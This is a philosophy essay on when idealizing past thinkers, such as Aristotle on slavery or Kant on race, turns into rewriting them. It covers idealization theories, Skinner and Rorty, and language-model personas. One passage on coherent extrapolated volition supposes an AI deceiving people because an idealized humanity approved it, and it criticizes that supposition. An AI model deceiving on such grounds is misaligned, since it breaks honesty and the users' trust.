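# Extrapolating past thinkers: when idealizing Aristotle on slavery or Kant on race becomes rewriting them

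## The question and the terms it needs

Extrapolating a past thinker means working out what they would have believed under better conditions, such as having more information or more consistent opinions. Philosophers and teachers do this often, mostly to apply an old author's ideas to a question the author never faced. It becomes controversial when the author did face the question and gave an answer that almost everyone now condemns. Extrapolation then tends to produce a better answer, which raises the question of whether that answer comes from the author or from the person extrapolating.

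The two most common cases are Aristotle on slavery and Kant on race. Aristotle (384–322 BC) argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every rational being must be respected, but he also ranked the human races with whites at the top. For much of his life he used this ranking to defend colonial rule and slavery, as Kleingeld documents in *On Dealing with Kant’s Sexism and Racism* (2019).

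Admirers of both men have thought that these views would not survive reflection. In *Aristotle Research Report #14*, an essay on a personal website, Saint-Andre (2020) responds to several charges against Aristotle, including that he was pro-slavery, by saying that his errors would have corrected themselves because he built his theories up from experience. The argument about Kant usually starts from his principles. Kleingeld reports that many moral theorists believe those principles show what is wrong with racism, which makes it easy to infer that Kant would have seen this too if he had thought the matter through. On her reading, he did drop his racial ranking at around seventy, so in his case the question is partly historical.

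### Four claims in one phrase

"What Aristotle would say" about slavery can mean at least four things. Take the sentence "slavery is unjust" and attach it to him in each way:

1. What he held: Aristotle believed that slavery is unjust.
2. What his other commitments imply: it follows from other things Aristotle believed that slavery is unjust, whether or not he noticed.
3. What he would accept after a stated change in his situation: Aristotle would agree that slavery is unjust if, say, he had watched freed slaves manage their own affairs for twenty years.
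4. What we ought to believe: slavery is unjust, whatever Aristotle thought about it.

We have to judge what Aristotle held from his texts, and on the usual reading the sentence is false of him. The paper *Aliens and Monsters*, however, treats the passages on natural slavery as a hypothetical inquiry, with conditions so bizarre that no natural slave could exist, and raises the possibility that Aristotle did not believe any slavery was just. Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues more modestly that we cannot plausibly take Aristotle's denial of autonomous reason to natural slaves without some restriction. Anyone persuaded by *Aliens and Monsters* has no need to extrapolate, because on that reading Aristotle never held the offending view.

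What Aristotle's commitments imply is a matter of logic. In *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, a short introduction to the argument, Lowe points out that Aristotle concedes that wars can begin unjustly and that natural slaves can have children who are naturally free. Most Greek slaves had become slaves through conquest, and others were born into slavery. Aristotle's concessions therefore imply that some of the people then enslaved should not have been. To conclude that slavery itself is unjust, one would have to add that there are no natural slaves, but Aristotle thought there were.

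An implication of a thinker's beliefs also does not settle what the thinker would do on discovering it. If someone believes A, B and C, and A and B together entail that C is false, consistency requires giving up at least one of the three but does not determine which. If Kant had come to see a clash between his ranking of races and his principle of respect for humanity, he could have dropped the ranking, which would have made him an egalitarian. He could also have resolved the clash without becoming one, by keeping the ranking and narrowing the principle to the people he considered fully human.

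A claim about what Aristotle would accept after some change is therefore a separate one. It is partly about his psychology, and it has no definite content until someone specifies the change. He might have kept his view of slavery after years of debate with its opponents, but he might never have formed it if he had grown up in a modern city. The phrase "on reflection" could refer to either change.

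The claim about what we ought to believe does not depend on Aristotle. Modern readers are more certain of it than of the other three claims, and much of the trouble comes from letting that certainty affect how they judge the others.

### Idealization, extrapolation and presentism

Idealization means replacing a person's actual judgment with the one they would reach under better conditions, such as fuller information or greater consistency. An extrapolation is a claim about what a particular thinker would endorse after a stated idealization. The idealization needs to be stated because otherwise it can be ambiguous. For example, Saint-Andre writes that Aristotle "at his best" would have adjusted his theories to match human experience. This could mean that Aristotle would have seen modern life and learned from it, or that he would have reasoned better about the life he did see. Evidence for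 one of these idealizations need not be evidence for the other.

Presentism is reading or judging the past by the beliefs and standards of the present. Historians mostly use the word as an accusation, and one of them, David Armitage, has called it "a term of abuse", a phrase John Quiggin takes up in *All history is presentism* (Crooked Timber, 2022). Lynn Hunt, as president of the American Historical Association (2002), complained that presentism encourages moral complacency, because we observe that the Greeks had slaves and that David Hume was a racist, and feel pleased with ourselves. She did not conclude that such findings are irrelevant or that historians should become relativists.

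The term has no agreed definition, however, and some of what it covers is harmless or even good. Armitage (2023), in *The Impulse of the Present*, distinguishes several kinds. One is the habit of telling history as if it led up to ourselves. Another is using present knowledge to explain past events, as when historians draw on the modern understanding of bubonic plague to study old epidemics. He defends this second kind, and he also defends historians who admit that present concerns guide their choice of questions.

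A presentist correction changes a view attributed to a thinker because we reject that view, and presents the new view as the thinker's own. Both conditions are necessary. A philosopher who writes "I shall use Kant's principle and ignore his views on race" has made a change because of a present belief, but has not credited it to Kant. A scholar who revises an attribution after a better manuscript is found may be crediting the thinker with a new view, but not because anyone rejected the old one.

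Presentist corrections can be very small. Kleingeld gives the example of a sentence such as "Kant regards every citizen as entitled to cast his or her vote". The words "or her" make it false, since Kant denied women the vote. A writer may add them out of courtesy, without meaning to say anything about Kant's view of women, but the reader comes away thinking that Kant held the opposite of what he argued.

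An extrapolation and a presentist correction can use the same words, so the wording alone doesn't show which one a claim is. Someone who says "Aristotle would have rejected slavery" might be relying on a specified change in Aristotle's situation and evidence of how he responded to similar changes, or only on their own rejection of slavery.

### A telescope for Aristotle

Some corrections to Aristotle are uncontroversial. He taught that the heavens never change. In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), the character Salviati, who argues for the new astronomy, says Aristotle would change his mind about this if he were alive.

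Salviati points out that Aristotle supported his view that the heavens are unchangeable by saying that nobody had ever seen anything new appear in them or anything old dissolve. Aristotle had also said, more than once, that the evidence of the senses should come before argument, and he had admitted that distance made it hard to say anything very definite about celestial things. Since then, astronomers had observed new stars in 1572 and 1604. Through the telescope, which made the heavens appear thirty or forty times closer, they had also watched dark spots form and vanish on the sun. Salviati concludes that it is better Aristotelian philosophy to call the heavens changeable because the senses show it than to call them unchangeable because Aristotle thought so.

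This correction looks innocent for three reasons. Aristotle's writings contain both the grounds for the old opinion and a rule for abandoning it. The idealization is small, since it only lets him look through the telescope. And the corrector adds an observation, which people can make without sharing any of Galileo's values.

Even here, Simplicio, the Aristotelian of the dialogue, objects that Aristotle first proved the point from principles and only then cited the senses in support, in which case the new observations would count for less. Salviati answers that Aristotle wrote his doctrine up in that order but must have discovered it the other way round. This is a plausible conjecture about how Aristotle reasoned, but it also supports Salviati's side of the argument. When Salviati asks what Aristotle would have said on seeing the sunspots, Simplicio answers that he does not know.

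Four scholars, including Martha Nussbaum, applied an argument of the same form to a moral subject. A blogger had cited Aristotle as proof of women's inferiority and asked at the end what Aristotle would think. In their composite reply, Pharos' *Scholars respond to Aristotle being enlisted in support of misogyny* (2017), the scholars answered that Aristotle, "if he was following his method", would want us to judge women by what we observe, which is that with equal opportunities they are just as capable as men. But they also complained that he did not follow his method on this subject. He claimed that women have fewer teeth than men, which he could have checked by counting. He needed no new instrument for that, so idealizing him here means making him a more careful inquirer than he was, which is a larger change than giving him a telescope.

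Aristotle already had some of the relevant evidence about slavery. Slaves in Athens were often skilled craftsmen, as Lowe notes, and some worked as bankers or accountants. He also knew the opposing opinion, since he mentions people who held that slavery is contrary to nature. Anyone who extrapolates his view by supposing he had new information has to specify what that information would be.

An idealization of Aristotle also has to address his moral premise, that slavery is just and beneficial for anyone who cannot deliberate. Lowe separates this from his factual premises, that some human beings cannot deliberate and that actual slaves are typically such people. Better information could lead Aristotle to give up the factual premises but keep the moral one. He would then think that there are no natural slaves but that it would be right to own them if there were, a position that few of the people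 who want him to reject slavery have in mind.

A further problem is how far Aristotle's view of slavery can be separated from the rest of his thought. Callard (2020), in *Should We Cancel Aristotle?*, thinks that readers of Kant or Hume may be able to set the prejudices aside and keep the philosophy, but that Aristotle's inegalitarianism "runs deep" because he believed that people have to acquire human worth and that some cannot. If she is right, correcting Aristotle on slavery means changing much more than one opinion. Elliott (2022), in *Poliética*, explains why readers prefer to treat his defence of slavery as an accident of its time. Doing so keeps the defence at a distance and lets them imagine the core of his project continuing without it.

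Galileo's character Salviati says that in law and the humanities there is neither true nor false, so a clever speaker can make almost anything plausible, whereas in natural science even a thousand Aristotles cannot make a false thing true. Someone who believes in moral truth will reject the first half of that remark, but they still need to say what evidence could settle a moral question, as observations through a telescope can in astronomy.

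People also tend to feel differently about the two sorts of error. Christopher Frey observes, in Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism*, that we easily forgive Aristotle for thinking that the brain's main function is to cool the blood, but less easily forgive his defence of slavery. Forgiveness concerns blame, though, which is a separate question from what we may attribute to a thinker. One can hold that Aristotle was blameless, since nearly everyone around him took slavery for granted, and still think that no amount of reflection would have changed his mind, or hold that he was culpable precisely because a little more reflection would have changed it. The rest of this discussion concerns only attribution.

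### What depends on the answer

Authority is one thing at stake, because people with opposed causes have wanted Aristotle on their side for centuries. Hall's *Who can claim Aristotle?* collects examples. When Charles II landed at Dover in 1660, a minister greeted him with a saying about kings attributed to Aristotle that appears nowhere in the surviving treatises. Defenders of slavery from the sixteenth century onwards quoted a surviving text, the *Politics*. In 1915 Dorothea Barrett argued from Aristotle's definition of a citizen that, if properly informed, he would have supported votes for women.

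The minister's claim was about what Aristotle had said, so a reader can check it against the text. Barrett's claim was an extrapolation, which is harder to check but relies on the same prestige. One could reply that the prestige should not count anyway. The scholars in Pharos call the blogger's reliance on great names a fallacy, although they too end by telling the reader what Aristotle would think.

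Callard wants Aristotle to stay on the syllabus because he disagrees with us fundamentally, and she thinks that facing this disagreement can help students work out why they believe in equality. A course that presents an egalitarian Aristotle without telling students he has been revised removes the disagreement. Kleingeld similarly worries that if Kant sounds like a decent egalitarian, readers are less likely to notice where his prejudices shaped the rest of his theory, and may carry those parts over into their own work.

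Language models raise a newer form of the problem. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. Its persona is the character that someone has instructed or trained it to speak as. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with the example of a model that can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, in the persona of Aristotle, assert the opposite.

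It is fairly clear what a user wants from that persona on astronomy, but much less clear on slavery. A student who asks it whether slavery is just might want to know what Aristotle held or what he would say now, and may not be able to tell which of these a first-person reply in character gives. Somebody has to decide which it should give. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system built for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in which written instructions set the persona's voice and values, along with rules for handling sensitive or contested history. A curator can change these instructions while the system is in use.

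The student can't easily notice such decisions. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, warns that students who ask a model to speak for the past have no easy way to check whether they are getting an accurate picture or a caricature. It tests models on types of writer, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, not on named individuals.

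## Philosophical theories of idealized judgment

Philosophers developed theories of idealized judgment to explain what makes something good for a person or what makes an action right, not to interpret dead authors. Many of them held that this depends on what someone would want or approve of under better conditions. To defend that view, they had to say which conditions are better and why. Anyone who extrapolates a past thinker faces the same two questions and often leaves them unanswered.

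All of these theories fit the form "thinker A would endorse p after change C", where p is a judgment or a preference. They differ mainly in C, which is everything that the idealization alters in A or in A's circumstances. In Galileo's example, A is Aristotle, p is "the heavens change", and C is a look through the telescope.

### What each procedure changes

Full-information theories idealize a person by changing what she knows. They start from the fact that people often want things that would be bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be unhappy, and someone who does not want pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Many philosophers have concluded that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart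 Mill, who trusted the preferences of people who had experienced both options, and counts Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among its later supporters.

Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), has a person bring the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and asks which desires survive. He limits these facts roughly to those that the science of the person's own day accepts or that publicly accessible evidence supports, which would exclude most of what modern readers would like to tell Aristotle, such as genetics or the history of Atlantic slavery. Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), sets no such limit. He imagines a fully informed version of the person and asks what this adviser would want the actual, uninformed person to want. An adviser Aristotle who rejected slavery might still want the Aristotle of the fourth century BC to keep quiet about it. The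 adviser's recommendations can therefore differ from his beliefs, and claims about Aristotle "on reflection" are usually about belief.

Both theories also concern a person's own good. Applying them to judgments about justice is a further step, because someone can know exactly what slavery is like and still regard it as other people's misfortune.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis ties value to what we would value after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. As Sobel notes, Lewis requires the idealized person to imagine accurately, but not to know every truth. For Aristotle, C would be an accurate imagining of a slave's life, including the fear of being sold, and perhaps of a city where nobody is a slave. Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, requires even less. He corrects A's false beliefs and lets A deliberate soundly from there, as when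 someone learns that the glass he took for gin contains petrol. Telling Aristotle that the slaves around him could deliberate perfectly well would be a correction of this kind.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer requires a much larger change. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth analysed moral judgments as claims about how an imaginary being would react. This being knows and can vividly picture all the non-moral facts, has no particular interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Turning Aristotle into such an observer would remove his preference for Greeks over foreigners and his stake in a society that relied on slaves, but also much of what made him Aristotle. Any two thinkers should end up nearly alike after this procedure, so the claim that Aristotle would reject slavery as an ideal observer adds little to the claim that an ideal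 observer would reject it. An ideal observer might not reject it, since impartiality alone does not rule out slavery. The principle that people who cannot deliberate should have masters mentions nobody in particular, so an observer could hold it without favouring anyone.

In reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), A starts from considered judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. A first sets aside some judgments, such as those A made in fear or while standing to gain from the answer, so a slave owner's approval of slavery might be excluded from the start. Rawls also distinguished a modest version, which smooths out irregularities in A's existing views, from an ambitious one, in which A considers every plausible alternative and the arguments for it. The modest version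 might well leave Aristotle defending slavery more consistently. It is hard to say where the ambitious version would lead him, and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it.

Badly chosen conditions C can already contain the conclusion p. If C requires Aristotle to "recognize the equal worth of all human beings", he will certainly reject slavery, but we learn nothing about him. Philosophers who want to avoid this restrict C to procedural changes, such as better information or greater consistency, which do not exclude any particular conclusion in advance. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates theories that use people's actual preferences from those that use informed or ideal ones, and defends only the informed kind. The further C goes beyond supplying information, the more room the person choosing C has to bring in their own values.

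### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify any of these changes. He criticizes philosophers who think that our responses make things valuable rather than merely indicate their value, so that a thing is good for A because A would want it. Enoch uses an analogy to argue that these philosophers have no reason to prefer the idealized response to the actual one.

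Charging a watch's battery or cleaning its mechanism can make it a more reliable way to tell the time. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. Suppose instead that it was noon because the watch read noon. A weak battery could then cause no error because, as Enoch writes in the passage that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". The usual reason for charging the battery would disappear.

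The same holds for judgments of value. Giving A more facts and more time to think makes sense if A's judgments track a truth that is independent of them. But if A's judgments make the truth, an ignorant judgment does so as well as an informed one, and preferring the informed one looks arbitrary. The theorists Enoch criticizes can appeal to actual desires, which fits their theory but implies that the woman in Sobel's example benefits from her unhappy marriage. Or they can appeal to idealized desires, which gives more plausible results. But if those results are their only reason for idealizing, they are relying on a standard of correctness that does not exist on their own theory.

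Enoch considers three other defences of idealization. The first is that a theory needs no justification beyond getting the cases right. He replies that we could in principle construct many theories that do this, so a theory needs something more in its favour. The second, which comes from Lewis, is that we ordinarily trust our desires more when we know what we are choosing. Enoch agrees that we do, but thinks the best explanation is that we tacitly believe in independent facts about value and expect knowledge to help us find them. The third is to admit to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat this position. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams presented their theories in roughly this spirit.

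According to Sobel, Enoch and other critics also suspect that subjectivists have rigged the idealization, perhaps unconsciously, to produce answers they already believed on other grounds. This is a general form of the charge of presentist correction. For example, a reader convinced that slavery is wrong might give Aristotle more information and find that he might still defend it. The reader then adds some impartiality, then a modern education, and stops when Aristotle agrees. "Aristotle would reject slavery after C" may well be true by that point. The mistake is to present the agreement as a discovery about Aristotle when the reader's own conviction determined C.

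Sobel doubts that subjectivists rigged their theories to produce particular answers. He argues that people with that aim would hardly choose full information as their standard, because nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of Brandt and Railton, but the same ignorance may make it easier to rewrite dead thinkers. If nobody can check what a fully informed Aristotle would want, an extrapolator can easily substitute their own opinions.

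Sobel's main reply is that idealization can have a purpose other than reaching a verdict known in advance. For example, in a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best, the testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case she still has toothpaste in her mouth at the first taste. They can do this double-blind, so that nobody steers towards a particular winner. These precautions are not arbitrary, because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour, even if only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite.

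Sobel argues that full information does the same for larger choices. It gives A what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of how each option would turn out. Someone who wants an option under a false impression of it wants, in a sense, something else. Basing a person's good on her desires is therefore itself a reason to correct the impression. Sobel also denies that such a theory must begin from actual desires to keep a person's good connected to who she is. For example, a visitor who asks locals about restaurants does not worry that their answers will leave her with alien desires.

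Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starting again from the observation that these theories usually count only some of our actual responses. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. If so, a reason for one kind of idealization need not be a reason for another.

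In Aristotle's case, Sobel's perfect forecast would justify showing him accurately what slaves' lives were like, or how a city without slaves would work. It would not justify making him impartial between master and slave, because a person can have a perfect forecast and still be partial. Sobel also grants that a subjectivist analysis becomes far more contentious outside matters of taste, and slavery is clearly not a matter of taste. But his example suggests that extrapolators could take the precaution of fixing C before they find out whether it leads the thinker to agree with them.

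### Many ideal Aristotles

A may have many possible ideal selves, and they may disagree, although C has so far looked like a single change with a single result.

One reason is that the order of learning can matter. Imagine two Aristotles who will both eventually learn everything we know about human abilities. The first begins by spending years among freed slaves who run workshops and banks, and he decides that the idea of a natural slave was a mistake. When he later learns about people with severe intellectual disabilities, he thinks of them as people who need care. The second learns about severe intellectual disability first, and he decides that natural slaves do exist but that he had been wrong about who they were. When he later meets the freed slaves, he thinks they were misclassified. Both men end up with the same information and agree that the freed slaves should never have been slaves,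 but they disagree about whether slavery could be just for anyone. Perhaps they would eventually reach agreement by talking, but full information doesn't guarantee it.

How A learns the facts could also matter. David Velleman objected to Brandt that people can respond differently to the same facts depending on how they represent them, and that no single representation is uniquely vivid. For example, a table of slave prices and a mother's account of the sale of her son may report the same transaction, but A might respond to them differently.

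Different procedures, or different settings of the same procedure, can also give different results. For example, whether Kant would drop his ranking of races or narrow his principle could depend on how much weight he gave to general principles relative to his many particular judgments about the world's peoples. Rawls's description of reflective equilibrium does not specify these weights. In physics, we can see which ways of weighing simplicity against particular observations have led to successful predictions. A subjectivist has no comparable check in ethics, since on that view there is no independent result to predict.

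One could try to choose C by A's own standards of good judgment. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that the good man judges each thing correctly and that students of ethics need a good upbringing before they begin. A procedure built on these standards would give weight to the opinions of well-raised Greek citizens and might never include a slave's. It would be faithful to Aristotle, but it could protect the view that the idealization is supposed to examine.

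Using the standards Aristotle would adopt after being idealized is no better, because it is circular. He would probably approve of his education in retrospect whether abolitionists or plantation owners had educated him. So the agreement of a re-educated Aristotle, such as the one Richard Rorty imagined, does not show that the re-education was an improvement.

Some extrapolations can be worthwhile despite indeterminacy, since the various ideal selves may agree about some things. Nearly every plausible improved Aristotle would condemn enslaving free people captured in an unjust war, because the actual Aristotle had already conceded most of what that judgment requires. Far fewer would condemn slavery as such. An extrapolator can therefore defend a modest p with some confidence, even though a more ambitious p depends on details of C that nobody can justify.

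### The coherent Caligula

The two Aristotles with different educations at least shared a starting point from which reflection might lead to better views. In a 1999 discussion of Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics, Allan Gibbard described someone who lacks such a starting point. His coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, wants above all to make other people suffer and makes no mistake of fact or logic in wanting it.

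None of the procedures that work on Caligula's own outlook reforms him. Full information does not help, because he already knows what he is doing. Vivid acquaintance with his victims' pain only makes that pain more attractive to him. His principles and particular judgments are already in equilibrium. Firth's procedure, which requires the observer to be dispassionate and otherwise normal, might produce someone who disapproves of cruelty. But it would do so by removing the passion that defines Caligula, and "normal" may mean only "not cruel" here.

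Sharon Street (2009) discusses Caligula as one of several "ideally coherent eccentrics." She holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so she accepts the uncomfortable result that an ideally coherent Caligula has reason to be cruel, although the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. She also emphasizes how unlike any real human being he would have to be.

Other philosophers deny that anyone can act immorally and still be fully consistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, credits Julia Markovits's book *Moral Reason* with an exceptionally clear case for this view, but argues against it. If Markovits is right and slavery is immoral, enough consistency would eventually lead Aristotle to reject slavery. But it would lead everyone else to reject it too, so the argument would be about what rationality requires of any agent, and we could make it without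 having read the *Politics*.

Unlike Caligula, Aristotle did not value the suffering of slaves, and he defended natural slavery partly on the ground that it benefits the slave. Factual evidence could therefore undermine part of his defense, as it could not with Caligula. But an Aristotle who gave up only his factual premises could be as coherent as Caligula, and so could a Kant who narrowed his principle to fit his ranking of races. The Caligula example shows only that such people are possible, not that the real Aristotle or Kant would have become one of them. Still, because they are possible, we cannot infer from a thinker's being wrong that he would have seen his error on reflection. That inference needs a further premise about what else he valued and how he dealt with objections.

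### How much can change

We could reform even Caligula by replacing his love of cruelty with sympathy, but it would be odd to report the resulting view as what Caligula thinks about cruelty on reflection. The same worry applies to less drastic changes.

Sobel recalls that he, Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb had all doubted whether one person could have a perfect forecast of every life open to them. Sobel's own example was a first kiss. After many kisses, a person can no longer experience one as if it were their first. Slavery presents a similar difficulty. Aristotle could not learn from the inside what it was like to be born into slavery and know nothing else while he still remembered his life as a free man. If he lost those memories, he could no longer compare the two lives.

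Rosati also worried that taking in so many different lives might require such great changes in a person's capacities and character that the resulting person would have no special authority to speak for the original.

Keeping A the same human being is not enough. Suppose someone had carried the infant Aristotle from Stagira to present-day Toronto and raised him there. In one good sense the adult would be Aristotle, and he would almost certainly oppose slavery. But we can predict this because almost any child raised in Toronto would oppose it, so we learn nothing from the prediction about the man who wrote the *Politics*.

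Railton's theory suggests a better criterion. He wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", and Sobel explains that Railton's theory avoids such alienation if the actual person's motivations respond to the more accurate picture. For extrapolation, the corresponding requirement is that A's existing commitments take A from C to p. The telescope meets this requirement because Aristotle already thought that the senses should come before argument, but the childhood in Toronto fails it because it replaces his commitments before they can respond to anything.

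Most of the changes people propose for Aristotle and Kant fall between these two, and there is probably no exact point at which A's view stops being A's. Small changes keep the thinker but may also keep the error, while changes large enough to guarantee that the error disappears may leave little of the thinker.

### Extrapolating everyone

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied the same idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the form used here, A is humanity, C combines information, reasoning power and a change of character, and the AI would act on the p about which our extrapolated wishes agree. Relying on agreement is partly a response to indeterminacy, but it assumes that our extrapolated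 wishes would agree enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that real societies work by managing disagreements that argument would not remove, and they reject the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share Yudkowsky's wish to replace people's present preferences with something better, but object that his proposal is "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want remains the only measure of what is right. If an idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deception, the AI would deceive. They would hold AI systems to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, which not even an extrapolated wish could override. Their honesty rule gives them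 something to check the result against, like a wall clock beside Enoch's watch. A scholar who says that slavery is wrong, whatever an idealized Aristotle would think, has an independent standard of the same kind.

### What a realist and a subjectivist can say about Aristotle

A moral realist believes that slavery is wrong independently of what anyone thinks or would think. A realist can therefore treat Aristotle's judgment as a mistake and ask whether better conditions would have corrected it. That depends on the source of the mistake, since more information would not have helped if the fault was in his moral premise. Realists can try to guarantee a correction by defining better conditions as whatever would bring him to the truth, but then every thinker, even Caligula, would accept every moral truth under such conditions. Realists do not need this guarantee, because they can say that Aristotle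 would have defended slavery after any amount of reflection he would have recognized as his own, and that he would still have been wrong.

The subjectivist's position is more awkward. If moral truth for Aristotle depends on what he would value after C, then the wrongness of slavery cannot be a reason to expect him to reject it; only his own commitments can. If the idealized Aristotle still defends slavery, the subjectivist can condemn him and, given the chance, free his slaves, just as Street can approve of stopping Caligula. But the subjectivist cannot add that Aristotle was morally mistaken by any standard that applied to him. A subjectivist who wants to say that he was mistaken needs the idealized Aristotle to change his mind, and so should be especially careful about choosing a C that makes him do it.

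## How historians of philosophy treat the errors of past thinkers

Historians of philosophy seldom speak of idealization, but they have argued for most of a century about a practical version of the same problem. A historian explaining what Aristotle thought has to use words that today's readers understand, and those words reflect today's beliefs. The historian can therefore improve Aristotle's views without meaning to. Much of the argument is about how to prevent this, and some is about whether improving his views is always a mistake.

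### Whig history and Skinner's maxim

The English historian Herbert Butterfield gave an early and influential warning against writing history to ratify the present in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He named this kind of history after the Whigs, the English party that had championed Parliament against the Crown. Its historians side with Protestants and Whigs, and praise revolutions provided they succeeded. Butterfield wanted historians to put things back in their setting. He used the example of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Showing that it was a feudal document in a feudal setting, he argued, removes the analogy we had imagined between it and modern liberties.

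A Whig historian might read Aristotle's concession that some wars are unjust as a first step towards abolition. In context, the concession helped Aristotle separate people he considered rightly enslaved from people he did not, and so keep slavery defensible.

The charge of Whig history is easy to make, and a 2012 column from the American Historical Association notes that Butterfield cited none of the Whig historians he criticized. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, offered something closer to a rule in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He held that we cannot say a person meant or did something if that person could never be brought to accept this as a correct description of what they meant or did. Skinner was opposing the idea that careful reading of a great book is enough to understand it. The New York Review of Books quotes John Plamenatz's version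 of that idea, that we learn more about Machiavelli's arguments by weighing them over and over than by studying the circumstances in which he wrote.

One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars debated whether he therefore held the doctrine of separation of powers. But that doctrine grew out of a theory about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody proposed until some two centuries after Marsilius died. He could not have meant to contribute to a debate whose terms did not yet exist. Skinner complained that even the scholars who concluded that Marsilius did not hold the doctrine argued this by quoting his text, as if the question made sense.

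The maxim works well for Marsilius because he lacked the concept, but it is less useful for Aristotle on slavery. Aristotle had the concept of unjust slavery and knew that some people thought all slavery was contrary to nature, so a historian who attributed that opinion to him would not be using ideas he lacked. On the usual reading, the attribution would be wrong because he considered the opinion and argued against it.

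How much the maxim excludes also depends on what we may do to the thinker before asking him to accept a description. We might only explain some unfamiliar words. We might teach him modern physics, after which Aristotle could agree that he had been describing the effects of gravity, or we might give him a new upbringing. The abstract of Skinner's essay suggests the smallest of these changes, since it rules out descriptions of what people were doing that they could not understand, but the phrase "could be brought to accept" allows much more.

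It is also unclear at what age the thinker has to accept the description. Skinner points out that Locke, remembered as a liberal, held markedly authoritarian views as a young man. In his thirties, Locke would have repudiated the opinions he held in his fifties. The same problem arises for Kant if he dropped his ranking of races at around seventy, because he might have accepted different descriptions of his view in 1775 and in 1795.

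The maxim concerns descriptions of what someone meant. Suppose that long arguments in the afterlife persuade Aristotle that slavery is unjust. He still should not accept that he meant this in the *Politics*, where he defended slavery. If he is honest, he will say that he was wrong. Even a successful extrapolation therefore does not change the account of what he held.

Skinner, Richard Rorty and J. B. Schneewind imagine a thousand-volume history of European thought and a gathering of everyone it mentions, raised from the dead. Gray (2012) quotes the passage in full in *The Intellectual History of Europe*. Each person first reads the passages about themselves, then keeps reading until they have mastered all thousand volumes. If the history is ideal, each of them will then endorse the description of themselves as reasonably accurate and sympathetic. By that time Aristotle's enormous re-education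 may have changed his mind about slavery. But he is endorsing an account of what he wrote in the fourth century BC, and that account could include his defence of slavery in full.

The thinker's acceptance of an interpretation is also better treated as a necessary condition for its accuracy than as proof of it. A resurrected Aristotle, embarrassed by what he had read, might gladly agree that he had been joking even if he had not been.

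### Rorty's two Aristotles

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought we should obey Skinner's maxim for some purposes and ignore it for others. In *The Historiography of Philosophy* (1984, reprinted in 1998), he begins with an apparent dilemma. Either we impose our own problems and vocabulary on dead philosophers so that we can argue with them, or we make their false statements look less silly by describing the benighted times in which they lived. He answers that we should do both, but separately.

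The second task is historical reconstruction, which explains what a thinker meant in terms the thinker could have accepted at the time. The historian has to set aside what we have since learned. As Rorty explains, this limits us to what Aristotle might have replied to his contemporaries, or to near-contemporaries he could have understood at once. We can still ask what Aristotle would have said about the moons of Jupiter, or Locke about trade unions, but the answers will not describe what either of them meant.

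The first task is rational reconstruction, which uses later knowledge and concepts to improve a position for use in a present debate. Rorty's main example is P. F. Strawson's 1966 book on Kant, *The Bounds of Sense*. Strawson agreed with much of what Kant said about experience, but not with his talk of things being "in the mind" or made by it, and in effect showed Kant how to make the good points without the bad ones. Rorty compares this to talking with someone who is brilliantly right about a subject dear to us but keeps mixing in outdated foolishness.

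Rorty thinks we want such conversations because we want to believe in rational progress. We want to differ from our ancestors on grounds that they could be led to accept. This gives us an interest in two Aristotles, the one who walked the streets of Athens and an ideally reasonable and educable one. The second might come to say that he had mistaken the early, classifying stage of biology for the essence of all scientific inquiry.

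Some of Rorty's other examples are moral. An ideal tribesman might come to see that his kinship system served an unjust economic order, and an ideal Gulag guard that he had betrayed his fellow Russians. An Aristotle who described himself as an apologist for an unjust institution would be a similar case. But Rorty adds that anyone who accepts such a redescription has become one of us, so we would learn about as little about the historical Aristotle from his acceptance as from that of an Aristotle raised in a modern society.

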